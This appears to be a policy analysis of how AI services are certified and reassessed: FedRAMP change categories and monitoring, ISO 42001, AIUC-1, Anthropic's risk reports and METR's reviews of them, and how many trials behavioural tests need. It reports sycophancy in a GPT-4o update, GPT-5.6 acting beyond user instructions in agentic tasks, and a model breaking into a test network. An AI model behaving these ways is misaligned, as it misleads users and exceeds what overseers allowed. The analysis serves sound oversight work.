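The exception is defensible because a repaired module should still compute the same thing. A standard encryption method has a correct output for a given key and message, and a tester can check that the new version produces it. No specification defines the correct output for a language model in this way, so a new snapshot looks more like a new algorithm than a patch. Some changes to an AI service would still count as repairs in the FedRAMP sense, such as Anthropic's correction of its routing fault.

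### Fixed cycles in schemes for AI

Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, last three years. Auditors return each year for a smaller surveillance audit and repeat the full audit before the certificate expires. They certify the organisation's management system for AI (its policies, division of responsibility, and procedures for assessing risks and handling changes), not its models. A company can therefore replace its model every month and its certificate will remain accurate, provided that it follows its procedures each time. A three-year cycle suits procedures because they change slowly, but a buyer learns very little from the certificate about the current model.

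AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires tests of the product itself. As designed in 2025, its certificate lasts one year, and technical tests take place at least every three months, the shortest interval of the schemes described here. The tests cover problems such as made-up answers, data leaks and attempts to bypass the agent's restrictions.

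An Illinois law, SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require this. How much anyone learns about a particular model from an audit will depend on whether the auditors test the model being served as well as review the company's procedures.

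A certificate could combine findings about the training process, which changes slowly, with findings about the model, which changes quickly. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, proposed separate findings on the training data, the training process and the finished model, and argued that certification has to follow a model's changes throughout its life. Their paper predates most of today's AI services, but the division is useful for setting reassessment intervals because a finding about a training process could stay valid after the model is updated. Such a finding can't replace tests of the model, however. When they applied the scheme to a malware detector, the training data passed with no sign of tampering, yet the finished detector missed every disguised attack they sent it.

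### Anthropic's risk reports

Developers also set their own schedules. Under its safety policy, Anthropic plans to publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The first report was dated 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) states that the second, published on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July.

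METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed both reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that in the February report Anthropic made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which left out the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since written that the company first had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Customers were therefore using a class of model outside the February report's scope for some weeks before the next report appeared. Anthropic's system cards, which describe individual models, narrow this gap.

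The August report had a different fault. In it, Anthropic discussed how much AI was speeding up its own research, and whether this had reached a level that it treats as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the wording of the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator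 implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The fault was in the report's content. METR was judging the models as they stood on 15 July, using figures that Anthropic already had when it wrote the report. Publishing every month would not have helped if each edition had contained the same sentence. The fault came to light because a reviewer could compare the private version with the public one. Access varies a good deal between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version.

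The August report was also out of date by the time METR published. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists unreleased models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. At least two of them came after the report's cut-off.

### A year of ChatGPT

With annual reassessment, test results on an AI service's behaviour can be out of date for most of the year. Suppose that an assessor had tested the behaviour of the certified version of ChatGPT on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI announced the certificate, and would return a year later. GPT-5.6 had reached agencies by early August, so assume that they all switched from GPT-5.5 on 1 August and that OpenAI changed nothing else all year. Agencies would then use the tested version for 96 days and a version the assessor had never tested for the other 269, or 74%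 of the year.

Shorter intervals reduce this share. FedRAMP's draft proposed nine months for Moderate services, the older label for Class C, which is ChatGPT's class. The AIUC-1 interval is three months.

| Interval between tests | First test of GPT-5.6 | Days on an untested version | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 27 April 2027 | 269 | 74% |
| 9 months | 27 January 2027 | 179 | 49% |
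| 3 months | 27 October 2026 | 87 | 24% |

These figures depend heavily on when a release happens to fall between tests. On the three-month schedule, the assessor would have tested GPT-5.5 on 27 July, five days before agencies moved to its successor. If OpenAI had made the change a week earlier, the assessor would have tested the new model on that date, after about two days of use. On average, a model released at a random point between two tests goes untested for half the interval, which is six months on an annual schedule and about six and a half weeks on a quarterly one.

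Two versions in a year is also a minimum. Between late April and the start of December, OpenAI's leading models went from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. A service that always offered the newest model would have used four versions in just over seven months, with almost five months left until the next annual assessment. The later releases would not raise the 74% figure, because the assessed version had already been replaced by August. They would raise the quarterly figure, since each could be in use for up to three months before being assessed.

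A yearly assessment covers less of the year if the assessor arrives late in a version's life. If a new version is released every *r* days and the assessor visits at a random time, the tested version has an average of *r*/2 days left in service. With *T* days between visits, it is in service for *r*/(2*T*) of the time. For a release every 96 days and a yearly visit, that share is 13%, so agencies use an untested version the other 87% of the time.

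A fixed interval also assumes a fairly steady rate of change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is evidence against that, although Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes unreleased models, so customers may not have seen the full speedup. If the estimate is about right, an annual assessment at Anthropic now has to cover roughly as much progress as two years used to bring.

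### Why keep fixed dates

A fixed expiry date has advantages that a more sophisticated trigger for reassessment may lack. Providers can budget for the reassessment and book an assessor, and buyers can easily see whether a certificate has expired. A fixed date is also hard to evade, because a provider can't dispute whether a year has passed the way it can dispute whether a change was large enough to report.

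A scheduled assessment can also catch small changes that add up over time. Each adjustment behind the sycophantic GPT-4o had looked beneficial, and a reviewer who considered them separately might have approved them all. A reviewer who compared the model with the version from twelve months earlier would at least have been looking at the total effect.

Scheduled reviews can miss problems. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one safety classifier's coverage that it hadn't noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog. The gap must have opened before the February report, so at least one scheduled review missed it. The August report did make the gap public, and Anthropic revised its earlier risk rating in that area.

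Thorough assessments take a lot of time and work, which limits how short the interval between them can be. Before a FedRAMP assessor tests anything, the provider must update its security plan, rehearse its response to incidents and outages, agree on the scope and brief its agency customers. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. It involved about fifteen interviews, frequent meetings with two of the company's specialists and a full report of around 100 pages, according to METR's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic finished training at least one new model during the study or shortly before it began. An assessor could run a standard set of tests far more often, but those tests would not have found the discrepancy between the public and private reports.

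The worst effect of tying a certificate to a date and a version, familiar from FIPS 140, is that it can give people a reason to put off repairs. Suppose a certifier had passed the sycophantic GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, and the certificate applied only to that exact configuration. The certificate would no longer have covered ChatGPT after OpenAI's emergency edit to the system prompt on Sunday night. A company whose contracts depended on the certificate might well have left the fault in place until an assessor had reviewed the repair. FedRAMP removed this incentive for encryption by letting providers install the repair before the review. To do the same for AI services, it would need a way to tell whether a change, such as an edit to a system prompt, is a repair or a new product.

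## Significant-change rules and where a new model falls

FedRAMP already sorts changes to certified services by security risk, rather than as repairs or new products. The category determines whether agencies hear about a change six weeks before it starts, up to two weeks after it finishes, or not at all. The rules apply only to a "significant change", which FedRAMP defines, following the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as one likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system", meaning how well the system is protected. A provider that replaces a model, edits a system prompt or gives a chatbot a new tool has to work out which category each change falls into, but only two of the examples in the 2026 rules concern AI.

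### Asking for permission

FedRAMP (2018) required a provider to file a significant change request at least 30 days before making the change. The authorizing official decided whether a change was significant. A change that was "more of the same" probably wasn't significant, but the long list of changes that likely were included a new virtual server, an upgraded operating system, a different scanning tool and a "new code release". For a company that releases code every week, most of its work could have counted as a new code release. Providers that added two or three features a month could apply for a faster process after passing an evaluation period, but it covered only features that didn't change the approved architecture or controls.

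FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, a page that the programme now keeps only for reference, describes the last version of the procedure:

1. The provider analysed how the change might affect security and discussed it with the agency's authorizing official.
2. If they agreed that the change was more than routine, the provider wrote a request and brought in an assessor.
3. The assessor studied the request and wrote a test plan.
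4. The official reviewed both documents and decided whether to approve the change.
5. The provider made the change.
6. The assessor tested the result and wrote a report.
7. The official accepted the change, or told the provider to reduce the risks or restore the previous version.

So the official decided twice, once on the plan and once on the result. Adding a model to an AI service the agency had already approved went through the same steps as moving a database. For a small change, the official might accept a letter from the assessor in place of the test plan and report. Mondaq's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards* (2025) points out that if a provider skipped the request, the agency could suspend or revoke its authorization.

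Vendors complained mostly about the wait. In a review of its own year, FedRAMP (2025) quotes a 20 December 2023 statement by the Business Software Alliance (BSA) that a request often took 4 to 12 months. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Final Comments on FedRAMP Modernization Draft Memo* (2023) gives the same range, and BSA repeated it in a March 2024 filing. Both groups represent vendors, and their wording is so similar that they were probably repeating a single estimate. But FedRAMP's own account supports the complaint, describing a few overburdened agency security teams that held up new features for the whole government.

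Delays of that length would make the procedure nearly useless for AI services. If OpenAI had filed a request for GPT-5.5 in late April 2026, when that model was its newest, the quickest of these decisions would have come in late August, after GPT-5.6 had replaced it, and the slowest in April 2027.

The wait also gave companies a reason to run a separate government version of their service, so they could change the commercial product without federal approval. According to FedRAMP, nearly every service it authorized in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was such a version, and these were generally worse and more expensive than the commercial ones.

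### From permission to notice

In July 2024, FedRAMP launched a pilot that let providers make certain changes without advance approval, LexBlog reported. Memo M-24-15 from the White House budget office, which FedRAMP reproduces on its site, similarly encouraged the programme to monitor how a provider manages changes "rather than individual changes".

FedRAMP released the general replacement as two drafts for public comment. In RFC-0007, dated 24 April 2025, it called the request procedure a "devastating bottleneck" and argued that the procedure rested on a mistaken idea of what an agency agrees to when it authorizes a cloud service. In its view, the agency accepts a product that the provider will keep improving, so the authorization already includes permission for most changes. FedRAMP added that one agency should not be able to block an improvement that others might use, and that officials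 should focus on their overall risk and leave engineering decisions to providers and assessors.

RFC-0007 was stricter about large changes than the final rules are. It required a provider to discuss such a change at two successive monthly meetings with its agency customers and to get an assessor's agreement before going ahead. The provider was also supposed to opt agencies out of the change automatically where possible, and assessors had to tell FedRAMP if a provider broke the standard. The final version only recommends that an assessor review the change beforehand, and its significant-change rules don't include the opt-out or the assessor's duty to report.

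RFC-0009, the guidance that followed on 15 May, made the provider "solely responsible" for choosing a change's category. Under the 2018 policy, the authorizing official had decided whether a change was significant. FedRAMP expected the great majority of significant changes to fall into the milder of the two categories that require notice. It told providers to use its examples for discussion, not as a checklist. None of the examples mentioned AI at this stage.

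FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) opened the notice system to all providers on the older Rev5 route in February 2026. Joining was optional, but FedRAMP hoped most would do so by the end of the year.

### The 2026 rules as a decision procedure

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the rules now in force for Classes B, C and D. New applicants on the 20x route have had to follow them since 4 July 2026. Providers that already hold a 20x certificate must follow them from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until the first independent assessment begun after that date. On the Rev5 route, the rules apply to new and existing certificates from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until 1 June. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), which runs to 1 December, lists no changes to the tests or deadlines since they were published.

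A provider first decides whether a change is significant. If it isn't, these rules don't require the provider to tell anyone. If it is, the provider applies the first category in the table below that fits.

| Category | When it applies | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Class change | The change is likely to move the whole service to another class | Obtain a new assessment; a notice is not enough |
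| Routine recurring | The change recurs regularly as part of running or repairing the service | Send no notice |
| Transformative | The change brings substantive potential security risks that need assessment in depth | Give notice at least 30 and again at least 10 business days before starting, within 5 after finishing, and within 5 after completing verification |
| Adaptive | Any other significant change | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |

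Class changes are the easiest to recognise. FedRAMP clarified in November that a provider seeking to move from Class B to Class C is applying for a new certificate.

Routine changes are either daily operations, such as adding servers when demand rises or updating firewall rules, or repairs, such as minor patches that break nothing and need no migration. Staff make the operational changes as part of their normal duties, without an executive's approval or a major effect on availability. FedRAMP also lists code that applies "normal fixes and improvements" in a regular development cycle. It discourages formal notices for any of these changes.

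A transformative change alters the service's risk profile or requires customers to do something new to meet their own responsibilities. It typically has its own project plan and budget, and it requires extensive updates to the security assessment. Moving to another infrastructure company is a transformative change, and moving large amounts of federal customer data to another data centre sometimes is too. FedRAMP expects such changes to be rare, and a small service may go years without one.

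All other changes are adaptive. They typically require the provider to do some planning, adjust its security documents slightly and check afterwards that existing functions still work, as when it replaces one database product with a similar one.

The 30 business days of warning for a transformative change are about six weeks, longer than the 30 days required in 2018, but the wait now ends on a known date and the provider no longer needs approval. After making the change, the provider verifies that the safeguards work and reports the result, including any new risks. These rules set no deadline for finishing the verification, although RFC-0007 had recommended seven days.

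Each notice must give the category and the reasons for choosing it, describe the effect on customers, include the impact analysis and name the person who approved the change. It goes to FedRAMP and to every agency that uses the service. The provider must keep twelve months of notices with its certification data but does not have to publish them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that providers must also list transformative changes in a quarterly report, but the firm's summary includes no such requirement for adaptive changes.

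In an emergency or a security incident, a provider may make even a transformative change immediately and supply the notices and assessment afterwards. If a provider is under a formal corrective action plan, FedRAMP may make it wait longer than the usual notice period or submit changes for approval in advance, as under the old system.

### Six changes to an AI service

FedRAMP's two AI examples classify changes by how they affect federal customer data. A change is adaptive if the provider adds models to an approved AI service "without exposing federal customer data to new services". It is transformative if the provider adds an AI capability that affects this data "in a different way" from existing capabilities, such as by using a new third-party service or training on the data.

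The table applies these examples and the general tests to six changes. "Stated" means one of FedRAMP's examples covers the case, and "inference" means someone has to reason from the general definitions.

| Change | Likely category | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New model version on the provider's existing servers | Adaptive | Stated |
| Another company's model, reached through that company's own service | Transformative | Stated, if the service is new to the product |
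| Fine-tuning on agency data, as a new capability | Transformative | Stated |
| Rewritten system prompt | Often not a significant change; otherwise routine or adaptive | Inference |
| Loosened safety classifier | Depends on what it blocks | Inference |
| New tool that edits or deletes agency files | Transformative | Inference, close to the example |

**A new model version** is easy to classify if the provider adds it to a menu under its own name, but harder if the provider retrains the model behind an alias, as OpenAI repeatedly did with GPT-4o. A provider might call that a normal improvement in a regular development cycle, which would make it a routine change that requires no notice. This reading conflicts with FedRAMP's definition of "regularly", which requires set intervals and a documented plan, because the GPT-4o updates had no obvious timetable. But the provider decides how to classify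 the change, and under the lenient reading the sycophantic update of April 2025 would have reached agencies without notice.

Adding a third-party model can be a transformative or an adaptive change depending on where the model runs, even though the same weights would give an agency employee the same answers in each case. If a search company adds a model and sends agency questions to the developer's servers for the first time, the change is transformative because the data reaches a new service. If the company instead downloads a model with published weights and runs it on its own certified machines, no new service receives the data, and the change looks adaptive. The change also looks adaptive if the developer's service was already part of the product and the company only adds that developer's latest release.

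**Fine-tuning on agency data** closely matches one of the rules' examples of a transformative change, training on federal customer data. The rules leave open how to treat the tenth fine-tuning run after agencies have received notice of the first. By then the provider regularly uses the capability, so it could reasonably call later runs routine, although each one produces a model with different weights. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* states that the company trains no models on customer data, so its own training doesn't yet raise this question for the federal version of ChatGPT.

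**A rewritten system prompt** is probably not a significant change in FedRAMP's sense if it alters only the chatbot's tone or the political claims it is willing to make, because the agency's data stays as protected as before. On that reading, an edit like the one behind Grok's antisemitic replies would require no notice to agencies. But some prompts do have a security function. One might tell the model to ignore instructions that attackers hide in documents to make it leak data. Removing that line would be a significant change, most likely an adaptive one.

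The same distinction applies to **a loosened safety classifier**. If the classifier stops attackers from extracting agency files, it protects the agency's data, and weakening it could well "alter the risk profile" enough to be transformative. But a classifier that blocks instructions for making a weapon protects other people, and an assessor concerned with the agency's data might regard a lower threshold as ordinary tuning. The tests for a routine operational change cover staff duties, availability and executive approval, but not whether the change strengthens or weakens a safeguard.

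**A new tool that acts on files** fits the transformative example well, though FedRAMP doesn't mention tools. A chatbot that could only read an agency's documents and can now overwrite them affects the data differently. A provider could defend treating borderline cases, such as a tool that exports an existing summary in another format, as adaptive.

The rules are clear only about where data goes. A provider assessing changes to a chatbot's instructions or safeguards, which can alter its replies within minutes, has to start from definitions written for other kinds of software.

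### How GPT-5.6 reached the agencies

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July 2026 and, according to Kelley, to federal customers a day later. Staff throughout the Department of Health and Human Services got access in late July, including to Sol, the most advanced of the three models, at several "reasoning levels", or settings for how much the model thinks before it answers. OpenAI needed no new certificate. A person familiar with the matter told Kelley that FedRAMP certifies the cloud service listed on its marketplace, and that the listed services, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform, were the same as before.

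The category OpenAI chose is not publicly known. Kelley's article mentions neither a category nor a notice, and no notice for GPT-5.6 seems to be public. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI sent none, because notices go to FedRAMP and the agencies, and OpenAI had said in April that it would use the notification process.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, written for services in the 20x pilot, probably applied, because ChatGPT held a pilot certificate and existing certificates don't have to move to the final rules until January. The final rules contain the same categories, deadlines and AI examples, so it matters little here which set applied.

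The dates make it more likely that OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as an adaptive change than as a transformative one. A transformative change would have required a first notice to agencies by about the end of May, but OpenAI unveiled the models only in late June, to a select group of partners. It could have privately warned every agency customer a month earlier, but that would be surprising. If the change was adaptive and OpenAI finished it on 10 July, the notice was due by 24 July, and agencies could properly have used the new models for up to two weeks before receiving it.

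Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested GPT-5.6 before the administration cleared its wide release. This testing was separate from FedRAMP's process, and a significant change notice does not have to include such test results.

Agencies would have had reason to want some of the test results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports a marked improvement in cybersecurity skills. It also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things the user had not asked for in agentic coding tasks, where the model works through a job by itself, though the rates were low in absolute terms. OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards, which for Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before. An official might have concluded from these results that the new model was safer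 overall, or that it should not touch live records yet. An adaptive notice would have had to summarise "any new risks identified", but FedRAMP doesn't specify whether a tendency to exceed instructions counts as such a risk.

### How much a change in behaviour counts

Critics could fairly object that these rules measure the wrong thing for AI. Moving an unchanged model to another company's data centres is a transformative change that requires six weeks' warning to agencies, although no user may notice any difference. Under FedRAMP's own example, a provider makes only an adaptive change when it replaces the model on the same servers with one that behaves very differently. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra would therefore count as adaptive as long as the data stayed where it was, even though Astra broke into a test network that Sol had failed to break into on every attempt.

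The provider can answer that the AI example doesn't override the definition of a transformative change. It must rule out that category before it can call a change adaptive, and the test is whether the change brings security risks that need in-depth assessment. Data flow is only one source of such risks. A model that exceeds its instructions while it has permission to edit an agency's files could corrupt records, and preventing that is a central aim of federal security rules. A careful provider could therefore treat the same model as adaptive in one product and transformative in another. The web service in the federal version of ChatGPT supports only chat for now, so a model that exceeds its instructions can do limited damage there. It could do more damage in the agents that agencies can build on OpenAI's API.

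This answer works only for behaviour that endangers data or systems, not for a model that flatters its users, invents statutes or treats applicants unequally. The phrase "security or privacy posture" does not easily cover these faults, no matter how large the change is or how much it harms the agency's work. The objection still applies to them because the notification rules have the same scope as the certificate.

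Even within security, the rules give providers a reason to choose the lighter category. A company that labels a new model transformative has to warn agencies six weeks in advance, so it must either reveal an unreleased product to them or give them the model weeks after everyone else. If it labels the model adaptive, it can release it to all customers on the same day and write the notice later. The provider chooses the label itself but must explain the choice in the notice, so an agency can at least dispute it. But if the provider decides that a change is routine or not significant, as it usually would for a rewritten system prompt, it sends no notice and keeps only an internal record that FedRAMP may request.

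OpenAI's federal product is a small example of how this may work in practice. Agencies received the new model family within a day of its public release. At that time, OpenAI's help page said the federal version still lacked live web search and used a stored copy of the web instead, and it listed a "Work mode" as coming soon. OpenAI doesn't explain why these features lagged behind the model, and there may be several reasons, but the delay is roughly what one would expect under rules that treat a new model as a modest change and a new route for data as a large one.

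### Prior approval and the agency's own decision

FedRAMP's experience is a strong argument against requiring approval before a provider makes a large behavioural change. Its old procedure required a test plan and an official's signature for anything beyond a routine change. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI edited the system prompt within days and then restored the old model. Under the old procedure, agencies could have been left with the faulty model while they waited for approval, much as users of validated encryption modules had to wait for certified patches. The emergency exception might not have helped, because FedRAMP doesn't define an emergency and excessive flattery is hard to call a security incident.

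It is also unclear what an official would be approving. The agency security teams that took months over requests understood the firewalls and databases they were reviewing. Few of them could judge from a test plan whether a new reward signal would make a chatbot flatter people, and OpenAI's own review did not stop the update that made its chatbot do so.

These are good reasons not to require permission, but they don't apply to requiring notice. A provider could tell agencies on the day of release that a model behaves differently and attach the test results it already has, without delaying the release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's system card already included the comparison with GPT-5.5. It would be harder to agree on which behavioural changes are large enough to report, because providers constantly retune prompts and classifiers, and an agency that received a notice for each change would soon stop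 reading them.

FedRAMP's other defence is that each agency keeps its own authorization to operate. Under the pilot rules, officials are expected to account for the risk that a provider will change the service. In RFC-0007, FedRAMP advised them to use the notices in deciding whether to continue, and to write to the provider with any concerns about an adaptive change. An agency that dislikes a new model can stop using the service without anyone else's consent, or forbid its staff to use the model for certain work.

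Agencies have that power, but most would find it hard to use against a particular model. Notice of an adaptive change may arrive two weeks after the change, and the rules don't require the provider to keep the previous version running. OpenAI makes snapshots available to agencies through its API as it releases them, so a team can keep using one model for a while, but the federal API doesn't include legacy models. Once OpenAI retires the version an agency examined, the agency has to accept a successor or find another supplier, even if it has built months of work around the product. Under FedRAMP's draft, the standard doesn't replace stricter terms in an agency's own agreement, so an agency can negotiate for earlier warning, as GSA has tried to do with a clause on notice of behavioural changes.

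## Continuous monitoring of security and of behaviour

An agency can find out about a change it wasn't told about if somebody regularly checks the service. Regular checks don't depend on the provider's opinion of whether a change was significant, and they can catch changes that nobody intended. FedRAMP has long required such checks, which it calls continuous monitoring, and is now making them much more frequent. However, they cover security, and checking a model's behaviour just as reliably can take thousands of trials for each update.

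### Monthly scans and the list of weaknesses

FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025) describes the older Rev5 procedure, in which the provider scans its operating systems, web applications and databases every month. The provider adds each flaw it finds to a "plan of action and milestones", a running list of open weaknesses and the plans for repairing them. It uploads this list every month with an inventory of its machines, and agency officials review both.

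FedRAMP suggests numerical thresholds at which agencies should act. When five or more high-impact weaknesses have been open for over 30 days, the agency asks the provider to explain. At 60 days it demands a formal corrective plan, and if that fails it can suspend or revoke its authorization. The provider must also supply evidence that nobody has altered the scanner's settings since the assessor approved them, because it could otherwise shorten its list of weaknesses by making the scanner less sensitive.

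A flaw can go unnoticed for a month under this system. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to repair flaws according to risk, starting with those that are exposed or already under attack. In response, FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly process "insufficient" and brought its replacement forward by almost six months. The new rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026. A provider that isn't ready can keep its certificate until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan shared with all agencies, and after that FedRAMP will revoke it.

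### Key Security Indicators and persistent validation

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 indicators for the 20x route. Each one states an outcome in a sentence, such as "Logs are persistently reviewed and audited." The provider decides how to achieve the outcome and how to check it, then repeats the check indefinitely, mostly automatically. FedRAMP calls this persistent validation. It prefers "persistent" to "continuous" because the checks run in cycles with gaps between them, and it remarks in its definitions on the "historical misuse" of "continuous" in federal policy.

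FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets the maximum intervals between checks. An asterisk marks an interval that FedRAMP recommends but does not require.

| What the provider checks | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status of machines and software, 20x | 1 month* | 7 days | 3 days | None set |
| Status of machines and software, Rev5 | None set | 1 month* | 1 month | 1 month |
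| Samples of similar machines, for weaknesses | 14 days* | 7 days* | 3 days* | 1 day* |
| Anything likely to drift from its approved state | 3 months* | 1 month* | 14 days* | 7 days* |
| Everything else, for weaknesses | 6 months* | 6 months* | 1 month* | 1 month* |

Resources that don't run on computers, such as staff training and written procedures, need a check every three months. In addition, FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires 20x providers in Classes B to D to have every indicator independently assessed at least once a year. The nine-month cycle in the earlier draft is not in the final rules.

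### One indicator from check to report

One of the 46 indicators requires the provider to keep reviewing its machines to ensure that they limit incoming and outgoing network traffic. Suppose a Class C chatbot provider keeps one agency's conversations in a database that should accept connections only from the chatbot's own servers.

1. At least every three days, a script reads the firewall's rules and compares them with the approved version. This is verification. A second script attempts a forbidden connection to confirm that the firewall really blocks it, which is validation.
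2. An engineer opens the database to the internet while looking for a bug and forgets to close it. The next check fails.
3. The provider records the failure as a vulnerability, because FedRAMP defines that word to include gaps in the indicators. A crash of the checking script would count too. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, the rule for the pilot, said this outright, and the final rules keep the principle.
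4. Within five days, the provider evaluates the weakness. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) asks whether an attacker could probably exploit it, whether traffic from the internet can reach it, and how badly agencies would suffer, on a scale from N0 to N5. Exposing most of one agency's data rates N4.
5. An exploitable, internet-reachable N4 weakness at Class C has a four-day deadline for repair or for a reduction to a lower rating. The deadline would be eight days if the internet could not reach it, and 64 if exploitation were unlikely.
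6. The provider describes the weakness in its next monthly report to FedRAMP and every agency customer, with the time of detection, the ratings and the expected date of any further repair. It should also handle an N4 weakness of this kind as a reportable incident until the rating falls to N3.

A provider that took all the time allowed would leave the database open for up to 12 days: three before the check, five for the evaluation and four for the repair. The last two deadlines are recommendations, so the provider could take longer. A provider that has not dealt with a weakness 192 days after evaluating it must label the weakness "accepted" and explain why. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires a summary of accepted weaknesses in a quarterly report, which agencies must review.

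### Reading a setting and sampling a behaviour

This procedure suits firewalls because somebody has written down the approved state and a script can read the actual state. Reading the same rule twice gives the same result, and a single mismatch proves a failure. The script can also cover every machine.

Parts of an AI service can be checked in the same way. One of the indicators calls for cryptographic methods to confirm that machine-based resources are intact, and a provider could use them to confirm that each server has loaded the approved weights file. A script could also compare the live system prompt and list of tools with the approved versions. That comparison would have been useful at xAI if someone had added the line to Grok's prompt outside the normal process. Servers running the sycophantic GPT-4o would have passed these checks, however, because OpenAI had approved that update.

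Testing how the approved configuration behaves requires asking it questions and judging the answers. The possible questions are endless, so any test covers only a sample. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so an unchanged configuration can succeed on a prompt once and fail on it the next time. People also disagree about the right answer to many questions. For example, a caseworker may want a chatbot to say plainly that a claim looks weak, while a lawyer at the same agency wants it not to.

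Even when people agree, a grader, usually another model, has to check thousands of answers, and its errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose that a chatbot invents a regulation in 0.1% of answers and the grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers. The measured failure rate will be about 1.1%, and ten out of eleven flags will be false. This is far from the kind of evidence that FedRAMP normally uses. FedRAMP reserves the term "deterministic telemetry" for factual, reproducible observations of a system, and excludes probabilistic inferences and the output of generative AI. Both exclusions apply to a failure rate that an AI grader estimates from a sample.

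### How many trials a behavioural claim needs

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For small rates, the bound is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000.

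Comparing two versions is a different problem, since both rates are uncertain. The usual convention accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and asks for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of the stated size. The number of trials for each version is then roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 trials per version.

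| Claim | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate is below 1% | 300, all clean |
| Failure rate is below 0.1% | 3,000, all clean |
| Failure rate is below 0.01% | 30,000, all clean |
| Rate has doubled from 10% to 20% | 200 per version |
| Rate has doubled from 1% to 2% | 2,300 per version |
| Rate has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 per version |

The trials must be independent, which is hard to arrange. A tester who runs 1,000 prompts 30 times each has 30,000 answers, but a model that handles a prompt well once will probably do so again. If the correlation between repeats is 0.5, the standard correction from survey statistics makes those answers equivalent to about 1,900 independent ones. The bound is then about 1 in 650 instead of 1 in 10,000.

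Testing several behaviours requires more trials for each one. A tester who checks ten behaviours at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm on an update that changed nothing. Correcting for this with a stricter level raises the number of trials per behaviour from 2,300 to about 3,900, or 39,000 answers per version across all ten. A large provider can probably collect that many short chat replies when it replaces a model, but hardly for every edit to a system prompt. Tests designed to be evaluated as results arrive can often stop sooner.

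Long agent tasks are expensive to repeat thousands of times. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the UK institute's Zero Energy network cost $168, so 2,300 such runs would cost nearly $390,000. Far fewer runs were enough to show the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, because one model always failed and the other always succeeded. A dozen runs can reveal a capability jump that large, but they would almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in 1,000 tasks.

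A provider can run a small set of tests on every edit to catch large changes, and save the full set for new models and substantial retraining. But comparing each version only with the one before it is risky, because small increases in the failure rate can go undetected and add up. If the rate starts at 1% and each update raises it by a fifth, detecting the first increase, to 1.2%, takes about 43,000 trials per version. After five updates the rate is 2.5%. It is better to compare each version with the one originally assessed, though this requires keeping that version running.

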